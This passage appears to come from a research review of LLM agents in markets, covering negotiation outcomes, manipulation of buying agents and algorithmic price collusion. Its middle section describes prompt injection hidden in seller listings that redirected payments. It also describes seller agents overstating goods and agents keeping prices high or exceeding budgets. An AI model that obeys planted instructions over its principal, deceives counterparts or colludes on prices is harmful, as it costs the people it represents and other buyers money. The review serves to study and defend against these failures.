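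Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents plan an exchange before every offer, naming one thing to give and one thing to demand in return. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. In one negotiation, both agents made sensible proposals but neither built on the other's. The buyer offered a concession on the down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

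The prompts may explain some of this softness. They stressed that making a deal was important and that any deal above the reservation value was better than none. The researchers also set that value at the worst contract an agent could sign, so agents had little reason to walk away. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, they found the same main pattern, but they used the same prompts.

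### The pull of the first number

In the car negotiations, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either agent cared about price. This looks like anchoring, the well-known human tendency to let an initial number pull later judgements towards it. The correlation doesn't prove anchoring, because an agent that opens high may also hold out longer.

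*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) varied the opening price directly. When the seller of a camera opened at $550 instead of $520, a buyer running on Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $445 instead of $432. When the buyer made the first offer, it paid $423. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, paid $486 when it went first, more than it paid when the seller opened at either price. These models are old, and the $30 difference in opening price had a moderate effect of $5 to $15 across the three models tested.

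In Project Deal, Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and several buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and sold it for $35. "Aggressive" sellers got higher prices, but they also had higher asking prices. The asking price someone gives an agent may therefore matter more than the tone they tell it to take, though people with better things to sell would ask for more anyway.

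### Comparison with an equilibrium

An agent can beat other LLMs and still bargain badly, so it helps to compare its play with that of ideal bargainers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a game with a known theoretical solution. A seller produces goods at $30 each and a buyer resells them at $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and they know each other's discount factors. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side draws correct conclusions from the other's offers where it can and always plays its best response from then on.

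Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba first negotiated with copies of themselves. They reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus, but took 3 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. When the surplus is discounted for delay, the agents keep only 66% of it instead of 96%. In practice, a round between LLMs takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test.

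More patient agents got a larger share of the surplus, as Rubinstein's model predicts, but the effect was smaller than predicted. With discount factors of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with a prediction of about 13%. With the discount factors swapped, the buyer got 71%, compared with a prediction of 91%. For all nine AI models, the split was closer to even than predicted. Going first made almost no difference, so the size of an opening demand seems to matter more than who makes it.

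A principal can also misstate its patience in the prompt. In Rubinstein's model, a more patient negotiator always does better, which gives principals a reason to exaggerate. When the true discount factor was 0.9, the highest that Liang and Xu tested, honest prompts were best on average for sellers using any of the nine models, as Rubinstein's model predicts. But buyers using five of the nine earned more when the prompt understated their patience. Liang and Xu identified the best setting by comparing three values on the same data, so the result would need a fresh test before anyone relied on it.

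When two models came from the same company, the stronger one did better, as in Project Deal. GPT-5.2 got 52% of the surplus when buying from the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini got 35% when buying from GPT-5.2. The differences between companies were just as large. When models bargained with copies of themselves, OpenAI's models got an average of 40% as buyers, Google's 50% and Alibaba's Qwen models 70%. In matches between the three companies' best models, Gemini 3 Pro got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen3-Max got 27% as a seller. Gemini typically opened by claiming over 80% of the surplus.

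Liang and Xu conclude that a more capable model's advantage in claiming value does not carry over to opponents from other companies. Their experiment doesn't quite test that, because all the matches between companies used two flagships. It shows that models of similar rank can bargain very differently. Testing their conclusion would require matching one company's best model against another's small one. The weakness of Qwen sellers also calls for caution about Cosentino's results, since Cosentino's main experiment used a Qwen model on both sides.

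### Budgets, losses and the people behind the agents

A bad split still leaves both principals better off than no deal, but some agents accept deals that lose their principals money. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any contract with a negative expected profit. Even so, 36% of negotiations between copies of GPT-4o-mini ended in a contract that lost one side money, as did 20% of those between copies of Qwen2.5-14B. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagships. Most of the errors came from buyers overestimating what they would earn from reselling the goods. An automatic profit check would catch such contracts before anyone signed them.

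Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found similar problems in consumer purchases. Their agents haggled over electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent had a budget that the seller's agent could not see. Some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers' agents sold below cost.

Buyers' agents with larger budgets also got smaller discounts on the same products, even though they were told to get the lowest possible price. They apparently treated the budget as a target, or at least stopped pushing once the price was comfortably within it. Understating the maximum might keep an agent from settling too early, but it will also make the agent turn down deals worth having.

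In Zhu's experiments, the seller's choice of model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, compared with at most 2.6 points when the buyer's model changed against a GPT-3.5 seller. If this held generally, shops would gain more from a good agent than shoppers would. But in Project Deal, the effects were about equal for buyers and sellers. Zhu's buyers always had to make the first offer and did not know the seller's cost, which may have limited what even a good buyer agent could achieve.

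Principals also differ in how well they instruct their agents. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) had people write instructions for buying and selling agents, then compared the results with those of people negotiating directly. The agents' results varied at least as much as the people's. The writers' gender and personality helped to predict how their agents did, although the agents had no information about either. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those between people, so a good negotiator is not necessarily good at instructing an agent, a skill Imas, Lee and Misra call "machine fluency". According to informal notes on a talk about the paper, bad prompts set strict limits, such as a maximum price, while good ones contained rich instructions.

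Anthropic, by contrast, found that instructions hardly mattered. Differences in method may explain this. Anthropic tested only the effect of asking for aggressive bargaining, and it wrote the prompts itself from short interviews. Participants in the other study wrote their own prompts, so how well they explained things could affect the outcome.

### Whether newer models resolve the conflicts

Studies disagree most clearly about whether better models negotiate better. Zhu and colleagues matched six sizes of Qwen2.5 against each other and against DeepSeek-R1, and larger versions got better deals as both buyers and sellers. Better models also had an advantage in Project Deal and the GPT-5.2 matches. But *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared people with four leading LLMs, reports that negotiating ability does not improve with better models. It also found that LLMs anchor at the extremes of the bargaining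 range whatever their leverage, whereas people adapt. Size probably explains part of the disagreement, because the studies that found an advantage mostly compared large models with much smaller ones from the same family. Differences among leading models may depend more on bargaining style.

DeepSeek-R1 was one of the best negotiators in Zhu's experiment but failed to profit from inside information in Cosentino's. These results are compatible because Zhu ranked models against each other, and a model can rank near the top while missing much of the available profit. Google DeepMind's *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) found a similar pattern. In bargaining games with several players, LLMs traded conservatively and achieved total gains similar to those of 216 people. Purpose-built statistical agents earned more by making aggressive proposals, even though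 the other players often rejected them. The ruthless agent at MIT had the opposite result, which suggests that toughness is profitable when a rejection doesn't end the bargaining.

The age of the models matters most for outright mistakes. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the MIT competition, was the worst at avoiding losses in Liang and Xu's experiment, while the flagship models they tested made no such errors when bargaining with copies of themselves. So the warnings about overspending may be out of date for principals who use a strong model, though not for those who use a cheap one. Age does not explain the tendency towards even splits or the gaps between companies' models, since Liang and Xu found both in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Those two models date from late 2025, and none of these studies repeated the car negotiations with a newer model.

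## Manipulating a buying agent through what it reads

A buying agent has to choose a seller before it negotiates, and most of its information about sellers comes from text they wrote. Sellers can therefore try to win sales by changing that text instead of the product or the price.

Manipulating a buying agent means changing its choice through text or presentation that neither changes what the options are worth to its principal nor improves the agent's estimate of that worth. Manipulation can also make the estimate worse. A restaurant's agent that truthfully mentions free parking is using persuasion, because the message helps the buying agent work out what the restaurant is worth to a principal who drives.

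Misreporting means giving false information to a mechanism that follows set rules. For example, a seller in an auction might ask $55 when it would accept $40, and the auction processes that false number as designed. Manipulation instead exploits a weakness in how the agent reads. A seller who lists a scratched phone as "like new" can do both, by misreporting to the platform's search filter and misleading any agent that reads the listing.

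Ordinary advertising mixes information with manipulation. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a sentence in a product listing sways an LLM. They showed the LLM two closely matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the LLM chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, now an old model, a recommendation from audio experts offset a 19.8% higher price on headphones. That may be sensible, since audio experts know about headphones, and the same sentence offset only about 2% on a coffee machine. But GPT-4o also accepted a 22.3% higher price when a listing said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product instead of saying that 1 out of 10 returns it. Both wordings state the same fact, so the extra 22.3% is due to manipulation, even though neither wording is false. The choice of wording made no difference to Llama-3.3-70B.

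### Four hard cases

A truthful description can be persuasive or manipulative depending on what the buying agent can check. Suppose a restaurant lists its dishes accurately but omits that it has no outdoor seating. If the agent can ask about seating, the listing is closer to persuasion, because the agent can still make the right choice. The listing is manipulative if the agent can't ask and the seller chose the facts to leave a false impression.

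An invented award is easier to classify. It makes the agent's estimate worse, and the meal is no better for it.

A reply timed to arrive first may be entirely true. If the principal is in a hurry, a fast reply might even be evidence of fast service. Otherwise the order of arrival has no bearing on the meal, and an agent that chooses a restaurant because it replied first has been manipulated, at least by this definition. The definition is about the effect on the choice, not who is to blame. A seller with a fast computer server has done nothing wrong, and the fault is mostly the agent's.

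The clearest case is an instruction hidden in a listing, which gives the agent no reason to prefer the product. This is prompt injection, which one entry in the MIT competition used on its opponents. It works because an LLM receives both its principal's instructions and a seller's description as text. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when the instruction is in material that the agent looks up. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker needs only a place to put text that the agent will read, and no access to the conversation between user and agent.

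### The Magentic Marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study such problems from first search to payment. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or home contractors, each represented by an LLM agent. All the data are synthetic.

A customer's agent receives a request for one to three items, such as a plate of flautas, and one or two amenities, such as live music. It searches the market and gets back a list of business names and descriptions. The descriptions may omit prices and amenities, so the agent selects businesses and messages them to ask. A business's agent answers and can send an order proposal, which names the items and the price. The customer's agent buys by sending a payment for one proposal.

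The customer's utility from a purchase is

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues set the value at twice the average price of the requested items, so flautas that cost $11 on average have a value of $22. A customer who wants live music gains $12 by paying $10 at a restaurant that has it, and loses $9 by paying $9 at one that doesn't. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases.

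Under ideal search, the software gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Under realistic search, the agents wrote their own queries and paged through the results. Welfare was lower, but the leading companies' models still did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking the amenities.

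When the list of results grew from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it could do. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents that contact more unsuitable businesses get more unsuitable proposals early on, and then accept one.

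### Taking the first offer

The agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. Across the models, they chose it 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of only 4.5. The accompanying blog post, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, gives 93.3% for the first proposal with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100% with GPT-4o.

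These percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 choices per model and setting. With so few choices, a ratio of 14 to 1 is imprecise, though its direction is hardly in doubt. Bansal and colleagues don't say whether the competing proposals were equally good. Their utility formula has no penalty for waiting, which could have made it sensible to take the first acceptable offer.

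Agents can also favour a place in a list that they see all at once, which is called position bias. The results here were better than for first-proposal bias, which concerns when offers arrive. Given three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, while the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors. The result for the larger models may not generalise, because *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found large position effects that differed from model to model on simulated shopping pages. In Buecheler's two-product test, GPT-4o chose the first product 56.3% of the time overall and about 65% of the time when the added sentences gave it little basis for choosing.

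### Fake awards and planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues also put manipulative text into business descriptions. They tried invented credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, and a basic and a strong form of prompt injection. The text had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and little effect on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, except that the strong injection worked on Gemini in some restaurant purchases. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulator. The last two also paid more to businesses with fake awards or popularity.

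Better models seem to be safer in these results, but every business used the same few prepared texts, while real attackers can keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and the model's family and training mattered more than its general capability. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which a seller normally can't. But even 0.5% is one success in 200 attempts, and thousands of agents might read a popular listing. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models on longer tasks, also found that greater capability did not by itself make a model robust.

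### Tests with models from 2026

All the agents in the Magentic experiments ran on models from 2025 or earlier. The closest test of newer buyers is *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026), which used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as buyers in a market for data tools, programs that fetch facts from Amazon or Instagram. Each platform had ten real tools and 360 questions, such as what an Amazon product's bestseller rank is. The researchers ran every tool on every product or account beforehand, so they knew which tool could answer which question. The buyer saw only the tools' descriptions, in a new random order each time, and picked a tool.

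Each tool had an LLM agent as its seller, which could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. The seller saw a sample of its tool's output, all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. It was told only to get its tool chosen more often. Five models took turns as sellers, and all five claimed more and more data fields, including some that their tools usually failed to return.

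Under four of the models, this did buyers little harm. The sellers mostly added fields that their tools really did return, which by the definition above is persuasion, and in 11 of 16 markets the buyers ended up answering more questions than at the start. Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of what the sellers claimed was missing from the sample output they had been shown. They also copied the most popular descriptions until the tools all sounded alike. The buyers then took the first tool in the list for 61–79% of questions, and their success rate on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, roughly what random choice would give. (Most of the researchers work at Google, which makes that model.)

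So position bias has not disappeared in 2026 models, but it determined their choices only when the descriptions had become useless and the first tool in the list was as good a guess as any. Unlike a real buyer, Tang's buyers could not try a second tool after the first failed or remember which ones had worked, so the fall to 30% probably overstates the lasting damage.

Sellers also make false claims about goods. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents, using models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In 15.4% of the deals that the tested sellers agreed to under ordinary instructions, the buyer's agent completed the purchase even though the seller had overstated the item's condition or didn't have the item. When the researchers told the sellers to exploit other traders, the figure rose to 33.4%, and the sellers' average weekly earnings rose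 from $20 to $33.

None of these 2026 studies repeats the first-proposal test, so whether newer models still grab the first offer is an open question.

### Competing on speed

An agent that takes the first acceptable offer may overpay on its principal's behalf, and if most agents do this, sellers have little reason to offer a good price. Suppose flautas cost a restaurant $6 to make and each customer's agent will accept any price below $22. A restaurant that cuts its price from $21 to $14 reduces its profit per plate from $15 to $8, so it needs almost twice as many customers to earn the same. The cut might attract that many if agents compare offers, but it attracts none if they take the first one. The restaurant would then do better to keep charging $21 and spend money on getting its offer in first. Every restaurant can reason the same way, so prices stay high. This is not collusion, because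 the high prices don't depend on a threat to punish restaurants that cut theirs. Sellers also have little reason to offer quality above the minimum that agents will accept.

This is an inference from how the agents choose, because the businesses in the Magentic experiments did not learn from one round to the next. Being first is also valuable in standard theory. *Competition for being visited first and ordered search deterrence* (2025) models a buyer who visits two sellers in turn, and each seller earns more from being visited first, at least when visits cost the buyer little. But a rational buyer will still leave for a better offer.

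The platform can also profit from the bias, since it decides who appears first. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes a platform that learns which rankings earn it the most, while sellers learn which listings sell. Sellers that bid more for a good position get the places that agents favour, and nobody needs to understand why this works. (The title uses "collusion" more loosely than this report does.) People also favour the top of a list, but the paper argues that AI agents have more uniform biases, so one trick works on many of them at once.

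### Changing the rules of the market

A platform could eliminate the advantage of speed by collecting proposals until a deadline and then showing them all together, much as a call market collects orders before it sets a price. The Magentic results give some reason to think this would work, since the same models that accepted the first proposal treated three identical businesses in a list evenly. But none of these studies tested the rule. The platform would also have to keep the list short, because some agents handled 100 results badly.

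Randomising the order of the list gives each seller an equal chance of being first, but it doesn't help a buyer who can't tell good from bad. Tang and colleagues shuffled the list for every question, and success still fell to about 30%.

Structured fields for price, condition or amenities leave less room for slogans and planted instructions than free text does, but sellers can still lie in them. The sellers in BazaarBench overstated condition by choosing a grade from a fixed scale. A structured format can also increase a slogan's effect if the slogan is left in. Buecheler and colleagues tested Jev, a model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of text. When they passed it the same product details as a structured object, the premium it would pay for a bestseller claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8%.

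Verification deals with the lies directly. Tang and colleagues propose that a platform publish its own records of what each tool returns, though they did not test this. Economic theory suggests that verified claims can also discourage selective descriptions. If sellers can prove their quality, the best one will do so. The second-best then has to prove its quality as well, or buyers will group it with the worse sellers, and so on until buyers take silence as a sign of low quality. This only works if buyers make that inference, and LLM agents may not.

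*Agent Bazaar* (2026) supports that doubt. One fraudster ran up to nine of twelve used-car sellers and passed off poor cars as better ones. Buyers' ratings exposed the fraud. Honest sellers kept almost perfect reputations, while the fraudster's fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. But the buying agents did not use this information systematically, and the fraudster took 10–17% of revenue when it ran nine sellers.

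### Changing the agent

In that market, extra software around the buying agent's model cut the fraudster's share of revenue by about 30% when the buyers ran on Gemini and there were six fraudulent sellers. The buyers still traded about as much as before.

Training might teach an agent not to take the first offer. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train a selling agent that faced three buyers. In one example, the untrained agent pursued the buyer with the slightly higher opening bid and sold for $19.00, only $0.25 above cost. The trained agent tried all three buyers first and sold for $32.50. This is a single example and it involves a seller, but the mistake is much the same, and a buying agent could presumably learn to compare offers too.

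In *INFUSE*, the best single defence against planted instructions was to strengthen the agent's own instructions, though this affected ordinary task performance differently across models. Filters designed for harmful chat messages did poorly on instructions embedded in an agent's surroundings. Simple warnings may also do little against exaggerated descriptions, according to earlier work that Tang and colleagues cite.

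Instructions to the seller's agent worked better. When Tang and colleagues added a sentence telling the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned, the sellers exaggerated only mildly. But the vendor writes those instructions and loses sales by including that sentence, so Tang and colleagues want developers to test how honestly a model sells before anyone deploys it as a seller.

Bansal and colleagues recommend leaving important purchases to people, with agents only assisting. A person who approves each purchase can catch a wrong item or a strange price. But if they see only the restaurant the agent chose, they can't tell that a cheaper one replied two seconds later.

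## Collusion: high prices and the threats that sustain them

Researchers who agree that AI agents often charge high prices still disagree about whether the agents collude, because collusion can look identical from the outside to high prices with another cause. Colluding sellers need a threat to keep prices high, but restaurants can do so without one if their customers' agents take the first offer.

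### Undercutting, and what can stop it

In Bertrand competition, firms choose their prices at the same time and customers then decide where to buy. Suppose two firms sell the same product and each unit costs 1 to make. If both charge 2, either can take the whole market by charging 1.99. The same is true at any price above cost, so in the only Nash equilibrium both charge 1 and make no profit. If the products differ a little, a firm that undercuts wins only some of its rival's customers, and the equilibrium price stays above cost.

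Much of the research on pricing algorithms uses the same simulated market with two slightly different products. Each product costs 1 to make. A firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells

100 × e^(4(2 − p)) / (e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1)

units, where the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, both firms charge 1.47, sell 47 units and earn 22.3. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92 and earn about 33.8 on each product. But if one firm charges 1.92, the other does best in that period by charging 1.66, which earns it about 41 and leaves its rival with about 20.

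Repetition can remove this temptation, as it did for the two bike sellers, and rounder numbers give the general condition. Suppose each firm earns 10 a period if both keep the price high and 4 if they compete. A firm that undercuts earns 18 once, after which the other firm competes for ever. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the price high is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth

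18 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that collusion holds if 10 ≥ 18 − 14δ, so δ must be at least 8/14, or about 0.57. At δ = 0.5, undercutting is worth 22 and colluding 20. At δ = 0.9, undercutting is worth 54 and colluding 100. The threshold always equals the one-off gain from undercutting (18 − 10) divided by the difference between the undercutting profit and the competitive profit (18 − 4). In the simulated market, the threshold is about 0.4.

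The threat is credible because competing for ever is an equilibrium, so neither firm could gain by abandoning the punishment on its own. A shorter punishment may also be enough to deter cheating. Each period of competition costs the cheat 6. One period can't outweigh a gain of 8, but two can if 6δ + 6δ² ≥ 8, which requires a δ of at least about 0.76.

The folk theorem generalises this result. In a game repeated without a known end, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the example, the firms could settle on 10 each or 7 each, and competing in every period is still an equilibrium. So the theorem shows that collusion is possible, but not whether it will happen or at what price. The simplest version assumes that each firm can see what the other charged.

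### Agreements, threats and mistakes

Some firms explicitly agree on a high price, as in a classic cartel, and competition law mainly targets such agreements. In tacit collusion, firms make no agreement, but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them. Prices can also be high when no firm would retaliate. A firm may not have discovered that a lower price would earn it more, or it may charge double its cost out of habit.

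High prices are therefore not proof of collusion, as *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) points out. The paper discusses a 2008 study in which Q-learning algorithms produced less than in the competitive equilibrium, which raised prices. The study described this as collusion, but output was even lower when the algorithms had no memory and no interest in future profits. Such algorithms could not have been punishing anyone, so they may just have failed to learn the best strategy.

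### Q-learning algorithms that punish

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning algorithms in the simulated market. Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so its table had 3,375 entries, one for each of 15 actions in each of 15 × 15 situations. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. With δ at 0.95, they eventually earned 70–90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over the Nash equilibrium, depending on how quickly they learned and how much they experimented.

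Several checks suggest that threats sustained the high prices. Algorithms without memory, which cannot punish a price cut, earned little more than the competitive profit. Impatient algorithms also did worse, as theory predicts. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the discount factor δ to 0.35, the share of extra profit fell from over 80% to 16%, and the coarse grid of prices could account for most of what remained. In a typical setting, both algorithms were playing a best response to each other in about half the runs, and failing to play an exact best response reduced their profit by only 0.2% on average. When one firm cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and prices then gradually returned to their old level.

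The main weakness of this demonstration is how long it takes. At a mid-range setting, the strategies took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if prices are set once an hour, though prices began to rise much earlier. Few firms would let an algorithm experiment at their expense for that long, but LLM agents don't need such training.

### LLM agents in the same market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learning algorithms with LLMs. Their main experiments used GPT-4, because it was the only one of five models that found the best price when it was the only seller. They have since added newer models, most recently in the August 2026 version.

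In each of 300 periods, an agent received its cost, a price ceiling, up to 100 periods of market history and the notes it had written in the previous period. The history included both firms' prices but only the agent's own sales and profits. The agent then wrote its observations, updated its plans and insights, and set a price. It did not know the demand formula or that its rival was a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, in case the LLM was sensitive to the currency unit.

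The experiments compared two prompts, P1 and P2, which both made long-run profit the top priority. P1 told the agent to explore many strategies but not to do anything that undermined profitability. P2 encouraged "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and reminded the agent that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation.

Both prompts, run 21 times each, produced prices above the Nash level. P2 agents charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 periods and earned 28.6, roughly halfway between Nash and monopoly on both measures. P1 agents charged substantially more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their combined profits were close to the monopoly level. The reminder in P2 did not tell the agents anything new about demand, since both kinds of agent answered yes in all 20 trials when Fish and colleagues asked whether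 undercutting usually increases sales.

Prices also stayed above the Nash level when demand varied at random or one firm had a better product. In another test, Fish and colleagues added a sentence to P2 saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly moved, although impatience should make collusion harder. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the added sentence is true for any δ below 1, and a δ of about 0.4 is enough to sustain the monopoly price in this market.

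### Looking for threats in notes and prices

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war. A measure of text similarity placed 221 of these closer to text about avoiding a price war than to text about starting one, and agents given prompt P1 had written about 60% of them. These counts prove little by themselves, because an LLM's written reasoning may not be what determines its choice.

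Fish and colleagues therefore changed the agents' reasoning to see how it affected the price. They reset each run to the start of a period between the 2nd and the 13th, replaced one agent's plan with a warning against price wars, erased its insights, and had it set a price again. In 3,024 such trials, the price averaged 0.039 higher than in the original run, while the monopoly price is 0.92 above cost. The increase was 0.058 for P2 agents but only 0.020 for P1 agents, perhaps because P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars. Inserting a plan to undercut instead lowered the price by 0.038.

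Since the two kinds of plan moved prices in opposite directions, erasing the insights can't explain both effects. This is good evidence that writing about price wars makes GPT-4 charge more. But the effect is small, and the trials took place long before the last 50 periods, when Fish and colleagues measured the high prices. The test also concerns what an agent writes about its rival, and the agent may be wrong about what the rival would do.

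Fish and colleagues looked for actual retaliation with a regression, which estimates how each firm's price depended on both firms' prices in the period before:

price = constant + a × own last price + b × rival's last price

For P1 agents, b was 0.10, so when the rival charged 10 cents less, the agent charged about 1 cent less in the next period. For P2 agents, b was only 0.02. The value of a was 0.48 for P1 and 0.28 for P2, so price changes faded over several periods, more slowly with P1. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a reward-punishment scheme in which P1 agents respond more strongly and for longer.

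However, a firm that never punishes price cuts would also produce a positive b. Suppose the rival cuts its price from 1.81 to 1.63. A firm that cares only about the current period does best to cut its own price from about 1.62 to 1.54, because it would otherwise lose too many customers. It cuts by about 8 cents when the rival cuts by 18, a response of about 0.43. GPT-4's response of 0.10 is much smaller, so the regression doesn't show that GPT-4 punishes price cuts.

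### GPT-5.2, and bidders instead of sellers

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. The average profit was 27.2 and the median 29.2, compared with 22.3 in the Nash equilibrium and 33.8 under monopoly. The average price was above the median price, but the average profit was below the median profit. This suggests that sellers in a few runs set prices above the monopoly level, which hurts them as well as their customers. High prices were therefore not unique to GPT-4, but the researchers did not test how GPT-5.2 responds to a price cut.

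Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Two bidders valued the item at the same amount, v, and competed for it 300 times. In a single auction, both should bid v and make no profit. The prompts again differed in one phrase, which reminded the agents either that lower bids mean lower payments or that higher bids win more often. With the first reminder, each agent earned 0.115v per auction on average, so the winner must have paid about 0.77v. With the second, each earned only 0.006v. A true and fairly obvious statement in the prompt therefore reduced the seller's revenue by almost a quarter. But nobody tested whether a bidder would have retaliated if the other had bid more, so this isn't proof of collusion either.

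### Forcing one agent to cheat

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested directly whether an agent would punish a price cut by its rival. They copied a running market, including both agents' histories, notes and random seeds. In the copy, they forced one agent to cut its price for one period, usually by 10%, and then let both versions of the market continue. Any later difference in the other agent's price was due to the cut, apart from some noise with OpenAI's models, which don't always give the same output for the same seed.

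Tran and Yu measured a rival's response to a price cut as the fall in the rival's price one period later, divided by the size of the cut. A rival that matches the cut scores 1 and one that ignores it scores 0. A rival that simply maximises its current profit scores around 0.4 for most of the prices tested. They counted a response as punishment only if it was larger than this profit-maximising response and the cut was unprofitable.

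A firm can deter a rival from cutting its price just by matching the cut a period later. If both firms charge 1.81, each earns 32.8 a period. A firm that cuts to 1.63 while its rival stays at 1.81 earns 36.7, a gain of 3.9. If it then returns to 1.81 while the rival matches the earlier cut at 1.63, it earns only 23.0, a loss of 9.8 that outweighs the gain.

Tran and Yu also ran placebos, agents that had no reason to collude. In the pricing game, these were LLMs told to maximise profit in the current period only. If a placebo shows the same pattern as an ordinary agent, the pattern is not evidence of collusion. The regression test failed this check. The coefficient b was 0.21 for a placebo version of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and half that for GPT-4.

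Another test changed the currency unit. Multiplying every amount by 10 is like quoting prices in dimes instead of dollars, so it shouldn't affect where the price lies between Nash and monopoly, whether or not the firms collude. But it does affect this if an agent follows a fixed rule, such as charging its cost plus 0.5. With a cost of 1, the rule gives 1.50, very close to the Nash price of 1.47, so the agent can appear competitive. With a cost of 10, the rule gives 10.50, so far below the Nash price of 14.73 that the same agent can appear irrational.

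Tran and Yu first tested their method on agents known to punish, to check that it could detect punishment. Q-learning algorithms responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the initial cut lost money, confirming Calvano and colleagues' result. The algorithms also cut their prices when a rival raised its price, so they seem to punish any departure from the usual pattern, not just undercutting. In a separate game in which agents traded an asset on private information, Q-learning algorithms traded almost as cautiously as a cartel would, yet did not react when one of them traded more aggressively. They were cautious because noise had made aggressive trades look bad early on, and they had stopped trying them.

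### Most prompted LLMs do not punish

Of nine LLMs that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Agents using the open-weight model Qwen3-32B did not, yet they charged almost exactly the monopoly price and earned 1.39 times the Nash profit, so high prices alone can be misleading. These agents followed one type of price cut slightly more than a firm maximising its current profit would, but so did the placebo version. When Tran and Yu multiplied the currency by 10, the price fell to a quarter of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

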